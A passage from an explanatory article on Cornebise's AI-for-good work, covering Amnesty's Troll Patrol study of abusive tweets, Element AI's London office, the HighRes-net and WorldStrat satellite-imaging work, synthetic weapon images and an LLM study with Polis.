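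The extra tweets would have made abuse look more common than it was. Importance sampling, the technique behind Cornebise's particle filters, corrects for this. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of all tweets. The random sample then contains 10,750 flagged tweets, and with the extra 60,000 they make up about 26% of the total. Each flagged tweet gets a weight of 5/26, or about 0.19, and each unflagged tweet a weight of 95/74, or about 1.28. The weighted sample again has the right proportions. (The actual weights also varied by day.)

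The classifier found only about a quarter of the tweets that people judged abusive or problematic. This made the volunteers' work less efficient but did not bias the estimates, because the weights depend on how often the classifier flags a tweet, whether or not it is right.

Volunteers saw one anonymised tweet at a time and labelled it "no", "problematic" or "abusive". Abusive tweets broke Twitter's rules, for example by threatening violence. Problematic ones were hurtful or hostile but less severe. Anyone who marked a tweet as abusive saw a message suggesting they take a break.

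More than 6,500 people eventually took part. Amnesty reported the number of tweets they labelled as 288,000 in its findings and 228,000 in its British press release. The lower figure is more plausible, since the team had prepared only 275,000 tweets. The 631,000 Marin gave in the podcast is probably the number of labels, which would be close to the three per tweet the team had planned.

The volunteers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Three experts who labelled a smaller set had a kappa of 0.54. On the type of abuse, kappa was 0.16 for the volunteers and 0.74 for the experts. Delisle and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to differences in how people perceive abuse.

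Cornebise lists the bootstrap as the method for analysing the labelled data. It recalculates the abuse rate on many resampled sets of tweets to estimate a margin of error. This margin accounts for chance in which tweets were sampled, but not for any mistakes the volunteers tended to share.

### What Troll Patrol found

Amnesty International's *Troll Patrol* (2018) estimated that 7.1% of the tweets were abusive or problematic, which amounts to 1.1 million over the year, or one every 30 seconds. The 1.1 million figure is for mentions, so a tweet naming two of the women counts twice. More than four-fifths were problematic rather than abusive. The table gives the shares by group.

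| Group | Problematic | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Asian women | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Latina women | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Mixed-race women | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Black women | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Politicians, left-leaning parties | 6.27% | 1.35% |
| Politicians, right-leaning parties | 5.07% | 1.12% |
| Journalists, left-leaning media | 5.44% | 1.13% |
| Journalists, right-leaning media | 8.80% | 1.98% |

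The best-known result is that black women were 84% more likely than white women to receive abusive tweets. Amnesty International UK's *Women abused on Twitter every 30 seconds* (2018) applies this figure to abusive and problematic tweets together, for which the difference was roughly 65%. For problematic tweets alone it was 60%.

The sample of politicians is nearly complete, so it supports conclusions about women in the two legislatures that year, while the sample of journalists does so for seven news organisations. Neither can show whether women receive more abuse than men, because the study included no men. It also missed tweets that had disappeared before Amnesty collected the data in March 2018, so the true rates were probably higher. Amnesty warns that the results would likely differ for other professions and countries. *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* (2024) reaches the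 conclusion in its title for British public figures in sport, politics and journalism, whereas Troll Patrol found similar rates for journalists and politicians.

The differences between ethnic groups should be read with more caution. Amnesty used public information to assign the women to groups, and calls the classification crude. The rates also appear to pool all the tweets about a group, so a few heavily targeted women can have a large effect on its rate. In an earlier analysis of the period before Britain's 2017 election, Amnesty found that Diane Abbott, a black MP, received almost half of all the abuse directed at women MPs. Troll Patrol gives good evidence that tweets mentioning the black women in the sample were more often abusive, but much weaker evidence about what a typical black politician or journalist experienced.

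### The classifier and Twitter's response

Element AI also trained a classifier on the volunteers' labels. The classifier combined BERT, a Google language model, with a component that learned from a list of possibly abusive words. The next table compares it with the volunteers' majority vote and with Perspective, an existing tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw. All three are scored against the experts' judgement, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

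| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Element AI's classifier | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Volunteers' majority vote | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

By these figures, if experts would mark 71 tweets in a typical 1,000, the classifier marks about 62 and is correct on about 31 of those. The volunteers mark about 92 and are correct on about 38. The classifier performed about as well as the volunteers, but neither agreed closely with the experts, who had labelled only 568 tweets for the comparison.

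Amnesty International described the classifier's accuracy as about 50% and explained that it marked two tweets in 14 where the experts marked one. That doesn't fit the paper, in which the classifier marks slightly fewer tweets than the experts, unless Amnesty was describing a later version. The 50% figure also isn't accuracy in the usual sense, since a program that called every tweet harmless would be right 93% of the time. Even so, Amnesty reasonably concluded that such tools can help trained moderators but should not replace them.

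Twitter objected to the "problematic" category. *Twitter is indeed toxic for women, Amnesty report says* (Dreyfuss, 2018) quotes a letter in which Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal, policy, and trust and safety, asked how Amnesty had defined the term, given "the need to protect free expression". The objection matters because most of the 1.1 million mentions belong to that category, and Amnesty accepts that some of them may be legitimate speech. But Amnesty was asking Twitter for better data, not for the removal of these tweets. On 12 December, the date of Gadde's letter, Twitter published its first figures on how it enforced its rules. Amnesty welcomed them but wanted a breakdown by type of abuse and data on moderators' response times.

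Investors reacted too. Citron Research, which publishes advice on shares, cited the study and called Twitter "the Harvey Weinstein of social media". Bloomberg (2018) reported that Twitter's shares fell by as much as 13%, and Cornebise's slides put the loss at $2.5 billion. Bloomberg also noted that the wider market was falling, so the study cannot account for the whole fall.

### Element AI's London office

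Cornebise met two of Element AI's founders, Philippe Beaudoin and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, at the United Nations' AI for Good summit. The company sold AI software to businesses, but Cornebise told Response-ability that its founders wanted a full AI for Good team from the start.

In January 2018 Element AI announced the London office, with Cornebise in charge and three aims:

- to help non-governmental organisations, international bodies and local groups use AI on global problems
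- to do the research on methods that this work required
- to support AI scientists and engineers in developing countries through fellowships and visiting posts

The company planned to employ more than 20 people there. In 2019 the AI for Good team had 13 people, in a company of about 500. Cornebise also worked on an internal ethics review with Jason, a sociologist in the company's design research team. For the review, Jason and a colleague interviewed staff about what might go wrong with their products.

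The Logic reported in September 2019 that Element AI had struggled to bring products to market, had little revenue and was losing staff. CDPQ's *Element AI Raises CAD $200M (US $151.4M) Series B Round* announced new funding, intended to transform the company's commercial operations. Cornebise left that year, though the timing alone doesn't show that the company's problems were the reason. Freddie Kalaitzis, joint lead author on the Troll Patrol paper, had also left by July 2020. In November 2020 ServiceNow, an American business-software company, announced that it would buy Element AI.

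### His rules for AI for Good

Cornebise's 2019 talk was partly a warning about projects like his own. He asked researchers, "Are you here to solve a problem or to illustrate your method?" He pointed to thirty years of failures in technology for development, such as One Laptop per Child, and used the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama's argument that technology only magnifies people's existing intentions and abilities. He therefore advised researchers to work with specialists in the problem, avoid hype and plan for years of upkeep, with engineers and designers as well as researchers. Otherwise, he said, the code from a weekend hackathon ends up abandoned online.

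Cornebise would not define "good" himself. In the Response-ability interview, he said that the definition depends on culture, that he had a Western bias, and that he followed what society and "the people who know best" had decided.

Later that year Mark Latonero, a researcher on technology and human rights, criticised such programmes in a *Wired* article called "AI For Good Is Often Bad". He argued that technology is often biased and doesn't address the root causes of poverty, crime and disease. Cornebise had already accepted much of this by adopting Toyama's view. The Amnesty projects were also more modest than the programmes Latonero had in mind, since they collected evidence for an organisation that already campaigned on the issue.

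His rules are harder to defend on two other points. Leaving the definition of "good" to a partner still means choosing the partner, and in Troll Patrol most of the headline figure depended on the partner's definition of "problematic". The projects also relied on others to fund their upkeep. Element AI put its abuse classifier online for three weeks. The Darfur detector relied on donated images and a team working for free, and Amnesty International wrote in 2020 that it still had no continuous supply of usable images.

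## UCL, open satellite data and independent work

Since leaving Element AI in 2019, Cornebise has been a consultant, company founder and adviser, and has kept an honorary post in UCL's computer science department. An honorary post at a British university is normally an unpaid affiliation for someone whose main work is elsewhere. Cornebise's post is separate from his earlier postdoc at UCL. His title appears as honorary researcher in an April 2019 podcast and as honorary associate professor in later biographies. He writes on his website that he is not currently teaching.

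### A planned venture and ShiftLab

When Ziemer interviewed him, Cornebise was planning a venture to bring machine-learning developers together with climate and human rights groups. The Marshall Institute at the London School of Economics was advising him on its structure. He wanted to work with organisations on the ground, attract new funding, and build reusable products instead of one-off projects.

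He described himself as "very much against tech-solutionism", the belief that technology will solve society's problems. On climate change, he thought it irresponsible to do harm now in the hope that technology would fix it later. He thought AI would be more useful for checking whether governments and companies keep their commitments, for example after a government introduces tax credits for cutting emissions.

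He also said that people must always stay in the loop, because full automation would fail and cause damage. His example was the fatal 2018 accident involving an automated Uber car, whose human supervisor later faced criminal charges. He used the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes all the blame for a failure that the technology helped to cause. The example also points to a weakness in the rule, since this car had a person in the loop.

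It is unclear what became of the venture. ShiftLab, which he co-founded in 2021, was also meant to build products, but his website does not link it to the venture or describe what it made. The staff figure of 31 comes from him. He also lists advisory work for startups and non-profits, including Amnesty International, and occasional technical checks for venture funds. His consulting clients have included pharmaceutical companies developing vaccines and the European Space Agency (ESA), which funded his largest project of these years.

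### HighRes-net: one sharp image from many blurred ones

That project grew out of Element AI's attempt to sharpen free satellite images, because detailed ones had proved too expensive in the Darfur work. *HighRes-net* (Deudon, Kalaitzis et al., 2020) describes the method. Cornebise is one of its ten authors, and it came out after he had left the company.

Several coarse images of a place can contain more detail than any one of them, because the satellite never lines up in exactly the same way twice. For example, a dark strip of ground might be divided into small numbered squares, with a bright spot in one of them. A coarse pixel covering squares 1 to 3 records the spot but cannot show which square it is in. The grid shifts slightly between images, so the bright pixel covers squares 2 to 4 in a second image and 3 to 5 in a third. The spot must be in square 3, the only one that all three pixels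 share.

Real images are harder to combine because nobody knows the exact shifts, and clouds, haze and noise differ from one image to the next. Earlier methods treated aligning and merging the images as separate tasks. HighRes-net learns both together, in three stages.

1. Encode. The program computes a reference image by taking the median of all the views at each pixel. It pairs every view with this reference and turns each pair into a set of numerical features. The reference gives the network something common to align to.
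2. Fuse. The network merges the encoded views two at a time, so 32 become 16, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Every merger uses the same weights, which keeps the network small and lets it accept any number of views. If the number is not a power of two, the program adds blank images and multiplies their contribution by zero.
3. Decode. The network enlarges the merged features threefold in each direction and converts them into an image.

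Training compares this output with a real high-resolution image of the same place. If the two are slightly misaligned, even a perfect output gets a poor score, and the network learns to produce blurry images because they score better when misaligned. Deudon and colleagues therefore trained a second network, ShiftNet, to estimate the shift and correct it before the comparison. HighRes-net does not need ShiftNet after training.

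The data came from PROBA-V, an ESA satellite with two cameras, one recording at 300 metres per pixel and the other at 100. The data covered 1,450 scenes, each with one sharp image and at least nine coarse ones. Many researchers make their coarse images by shrinking sharp ones, but a network trained that way mostly learns to undo the shrinking and does badly on real images.

ESA ran a competition using these scenes. Scores were based on a logarithmic measure of pixel error that excludes clouds and corrects for brightness. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 equals ESA's simple baseline, which enlarges and averages the clearest views.

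| Method | Public leaderboard | Final leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image network | 1.0095 | 1.0084 |
| ESA baseline | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Average of six sharpened views, aligned | 0.9808 | 0.9794 |
| HighRes-net | 0.9496 | 0.9488 |
| HighRes-net, two versions averaged | 0.9474 | 0.9477 |
| DeepSUM, a competing network | 0.9488 | 0.9474 |

According to the paper's abstract, HighRes-net "topped" the competition. It led the public leaderboard, but DeepSUM finished ahead on the final one by a negligible 0.0003. HighRes-net had a clearer advantage in training time. It trained in nine hours, against several days to a week for DeepSUM, because it merges the views before enlarging them. The single-image network scored poorly, which supports the case for using several views. In further tests, the gain from adding views levelled off at about 16.

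### Invented detail

A network that sharpens a single image has to guess the missing detail from the images it trained on, and it may draw a plausible building where there is none. Deudon and colleagues warn that such additions would make an image nearly worthless as scientific, legal or forensic evidence. Using several views gives the network more real information, which reduces the guessing but does not eliminate it. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to ensure the detail is authentic, and say that real applications will need a measure of the network's uncertainty.

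Because the competition score averages errors over whole images, a network could score well and still invent or erase a hut. PROBA-V's images were also far too coarse for Amnesty's purposes. Even after sharpening, one pixel covers about as much ground as a whole tile in Decode Darfur, where volunteers were looking for individual huts.

### WorldStrat

Training a network for finer images required pairs of finer images, and few were freely available. Cornebise used ESA funding to hire Freddie Kalaitzis, a former Element AI colleague, and Ivan Oršolić through his company, Why How Ltd, and worked unpaid himself. They assembled the data between March 2021 and June 2022. *Open High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Cornebise, Oršolić and Kalaitzis, 2022) presents the resulting dataset, WorldStrat.

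The dataset covers 9,820 square kilometres in 3,937 tiles, each about 1.6 km across. Each tile has one image from the commercial SPOT satellites, at 1.5 metres per pixel in black and white and 6 metres in colour. It also has 16 images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite system whose images are free, at 10 metres per pixel or coarser. A 10-metre pixel covers as much ground as about 44 pixels of 1.5 metres.

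The team wanted a dataset that would be useful for many purposes, so they sampled each type of land in proportion to the cube root of its frequency. If forest covers 27 times as much land as wetland, the sample has three times as many forest tiles. This was a compromise between a random sample, which would have contained very little of the rarer types, and an equal number of each type, which would have ignored how common they are. The team applied the same rule to settlements of different densities, and added places that existing datasets tend to leave out.

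| Source of locations | Tiles | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use and settlement maps | 2,407 | Random within each type, with cube-root proportions |
| UN refugee agency (UNHCR) | 981 | Random, at least 10 km apart |
| ASMSpotter, which tracks illegal mining | 351 | 39 sites, nine tiles each |
| Amnesty International | 198 | 22 sites, nine tiles each |

Settlements make up 43% of the tiles, far more than their share of the Earth's land. This suits a training set, but an average score on WorldStrat is weak evidence of performance on typical land. The sample also includes only places that a SPOT customer had already paid to photograph. SpaceNet, an older collection, covers a slightly larger area, but it concentrates on cities and has no matching series of low-resolution images.

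The Amnesty sites include prisons, barracks and mass graves. Cornebise had withheld the Darfur data, but this time he and his co-authors published the coordinates. UNHCR had already released its locations, and the human rights experts they consulted cited as a precedent Human Rights Watch's 2012 map of torture centres in Syria, which local forces already knew about. This is a reasonable defence for the refugee settlements, but it is less complete for the human rights sites, because the team acknowledges listing some of them for the first time.

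To show how the dataset could be used, the team trained three networks to sharpen Sentinel-2 images from 10 metres per pixel to about 3. The first worked from a single image, the second extended it to several images, and the third was a version of HighRes-net adapted to colour and simplified so that it trained in about half an hour on one graphics processor. They trained each network three times. The average scores differed, apparently by more than chance, but the differences were tiny compared with the variation from one image to another. Cornebise and colleagues conclude that the field needs better algorithms and should stop relying on averages to compare them.

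The benchmark therefore does not show that free images can replace expensive ones. Testing that would require running a practical task, such as detecting destroyed buildings, on both the sharpened images and the real high-resolution ones. Timing is another difficulty, because Sentinel-2 passes about every five days, so 16 images span about 75 days. If a village burned down halfway through, half the images would show it intact. The team says the method suits permanent structures better than things that change quickly.

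The images, code and trained networks are public, so other researchers can check and extend this work. Airbus, which operates SPOT, allows only non-commercial use of its images.

### Synthetic images of weapons

A shortage of images also held back Forensic Architecture, a research group that investigates human rights violations. It wanted to find out where police and soldiers were using the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas grenade made by the American company Safariland. Tear gas exports from the United States are not usually public record, so photographs posted online are often the only evidence. A trained researcher found 173 images in a full week of searching, too few to train a classifier in the usual way.

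In *Objects of violence* (2020), Kermode, Akturk and colleagues, with Cornebise as last author, made training images from a 3D model of the grenade. They varied the dirt, scratches, labels, lighting and camera position, and produced 700 realistic images and 20,000 simpler ones with random backgrounds and floating shapes. A network can learn to recognise the look of computer graphics instead of the grenade, so they also trained a second network to tell real photographs from rendered images, and adjusted the first to stop the second from telling them apart.

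On a small set of real photographs, the synthetic images improved the results and made training faster. The adjustment for computer graphics helped a simple classifier considerably and a pixel-labelling network less, but made no difference to a third design that outlines separate objects.

The paper also describes a trial in a real investigation into Russian tanks in Ukraine in 2014. An expert had spent three weeks finding 37 relevant videos. The group's software, Mtriage, then downloaded and ranked about 600 videos in four hours, and in under 20 minutes the same expert found two important ones he had missed. The result is promising for the software, but it is not evidence that synthetic images work, because the classifier in this trial was trained on ordinary photographs. Kermode and colleagues insist that experts must verify every result, since the findings may have legal consequences.

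The computer vision group VFRAME has used the same idea. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes how the group made 10,000 synthetic images of cluster munitions and their blast sites. Investigators used them to search 350,000 hours of video from Syria.

### Ten guidelines for social good

Cornebise is second of 24 authors on *AI for social good* (Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues, 2020), a *Nature Communications* paper that gives ten guidelines based on experience from such projects. The guidelines came out of working groups at a 2019 seminar for AI researchers and development organisations. The paper recommends realistic expectations, simple solutions, clear goals, long partnerships and careful handling of data, much as Cornebise had in his talk that year.

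One of the paper's three case studies is about Shaqodoon, an organisation that collects spoken feedback from citizens in Somalia. It hoped to use AI to pick out complaints and estimated that it had up to 80,000 recordings to train it on. Only 72 had good labels in a usable format, so the project had to go back to collecting data.

These guidelines are recommendations. Tomašev and colleagues did not test them by comparing projects that followed them with projects that did not. Troll Patrol, their example of a mature project, matches all ten, but Cornebise's team had worked on it and the matching was done in hindsight.

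### Language models and Polis

Cornebise co-authored *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), a paper about an online platform for large public discussions. Polis participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software sorts participants into groups with similar votes and identifies statements that all the groups support. Writing a report on the results can take an analyst dozens of hours, and the paper examines whether a large language model could help. It lists Cornebise under the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis. Several of his co-authors worked at Anthropic, and the team tested its model, Claude.

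Most of the tests used a 2018 discussion among about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Two of the tests produced measurements. In the first, the researchers showed a language model a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. In the second, Claude voted on the statements itself, and its votes were significantly closer to those of the more progressive of the two groups of residents.

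The evidence for the other uses is weaker. Claude's topic lists and summaries agreed with the researchers' own reading, and the summaries improved when a newer version could process the whole discussion at once, but nobody scored them. Claude also wrote statements intended to win support from both groups, but no residents voted on them.

Small and colleagues' firmest recommendation is about prediction, which went best in their tests. Accurate predictions might tempt governments to simulate the public instead of asking it, and the researchers say that prediction should be "used only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them". They argue that good average results can hide errors about people whose opinions don't fit the usual patterns. They also want participants to check any summary of their views.

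Bowling Green has since tried the combination. Apolitical reports that the county ran a new Polis discussion from 14 February to 17 March 2025, and that Sensemaker, a Gemini-based tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the responses by theme. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes, according to PBS. Gizmodo reports an average saving of 28 work days, but this figure comes from Jigsaw's own survey of local leaders.

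A larger test supports the concern about unusual opinions. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 4,500 people to give their opinion on a question and then rate a summary of everyone's opinions. Summaries by language models tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order of the comments also affects a model's summary.

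Polis's own groups are also less certain than they appear. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis discussions. The software updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, and can form only two to five groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched Polis's in only 70 of the 112 discussions where he could compare them. He does not claim his numbers are more correct. But a language model asked to describe what "the two groups" think will write about two groups, even where the same votes could support four.
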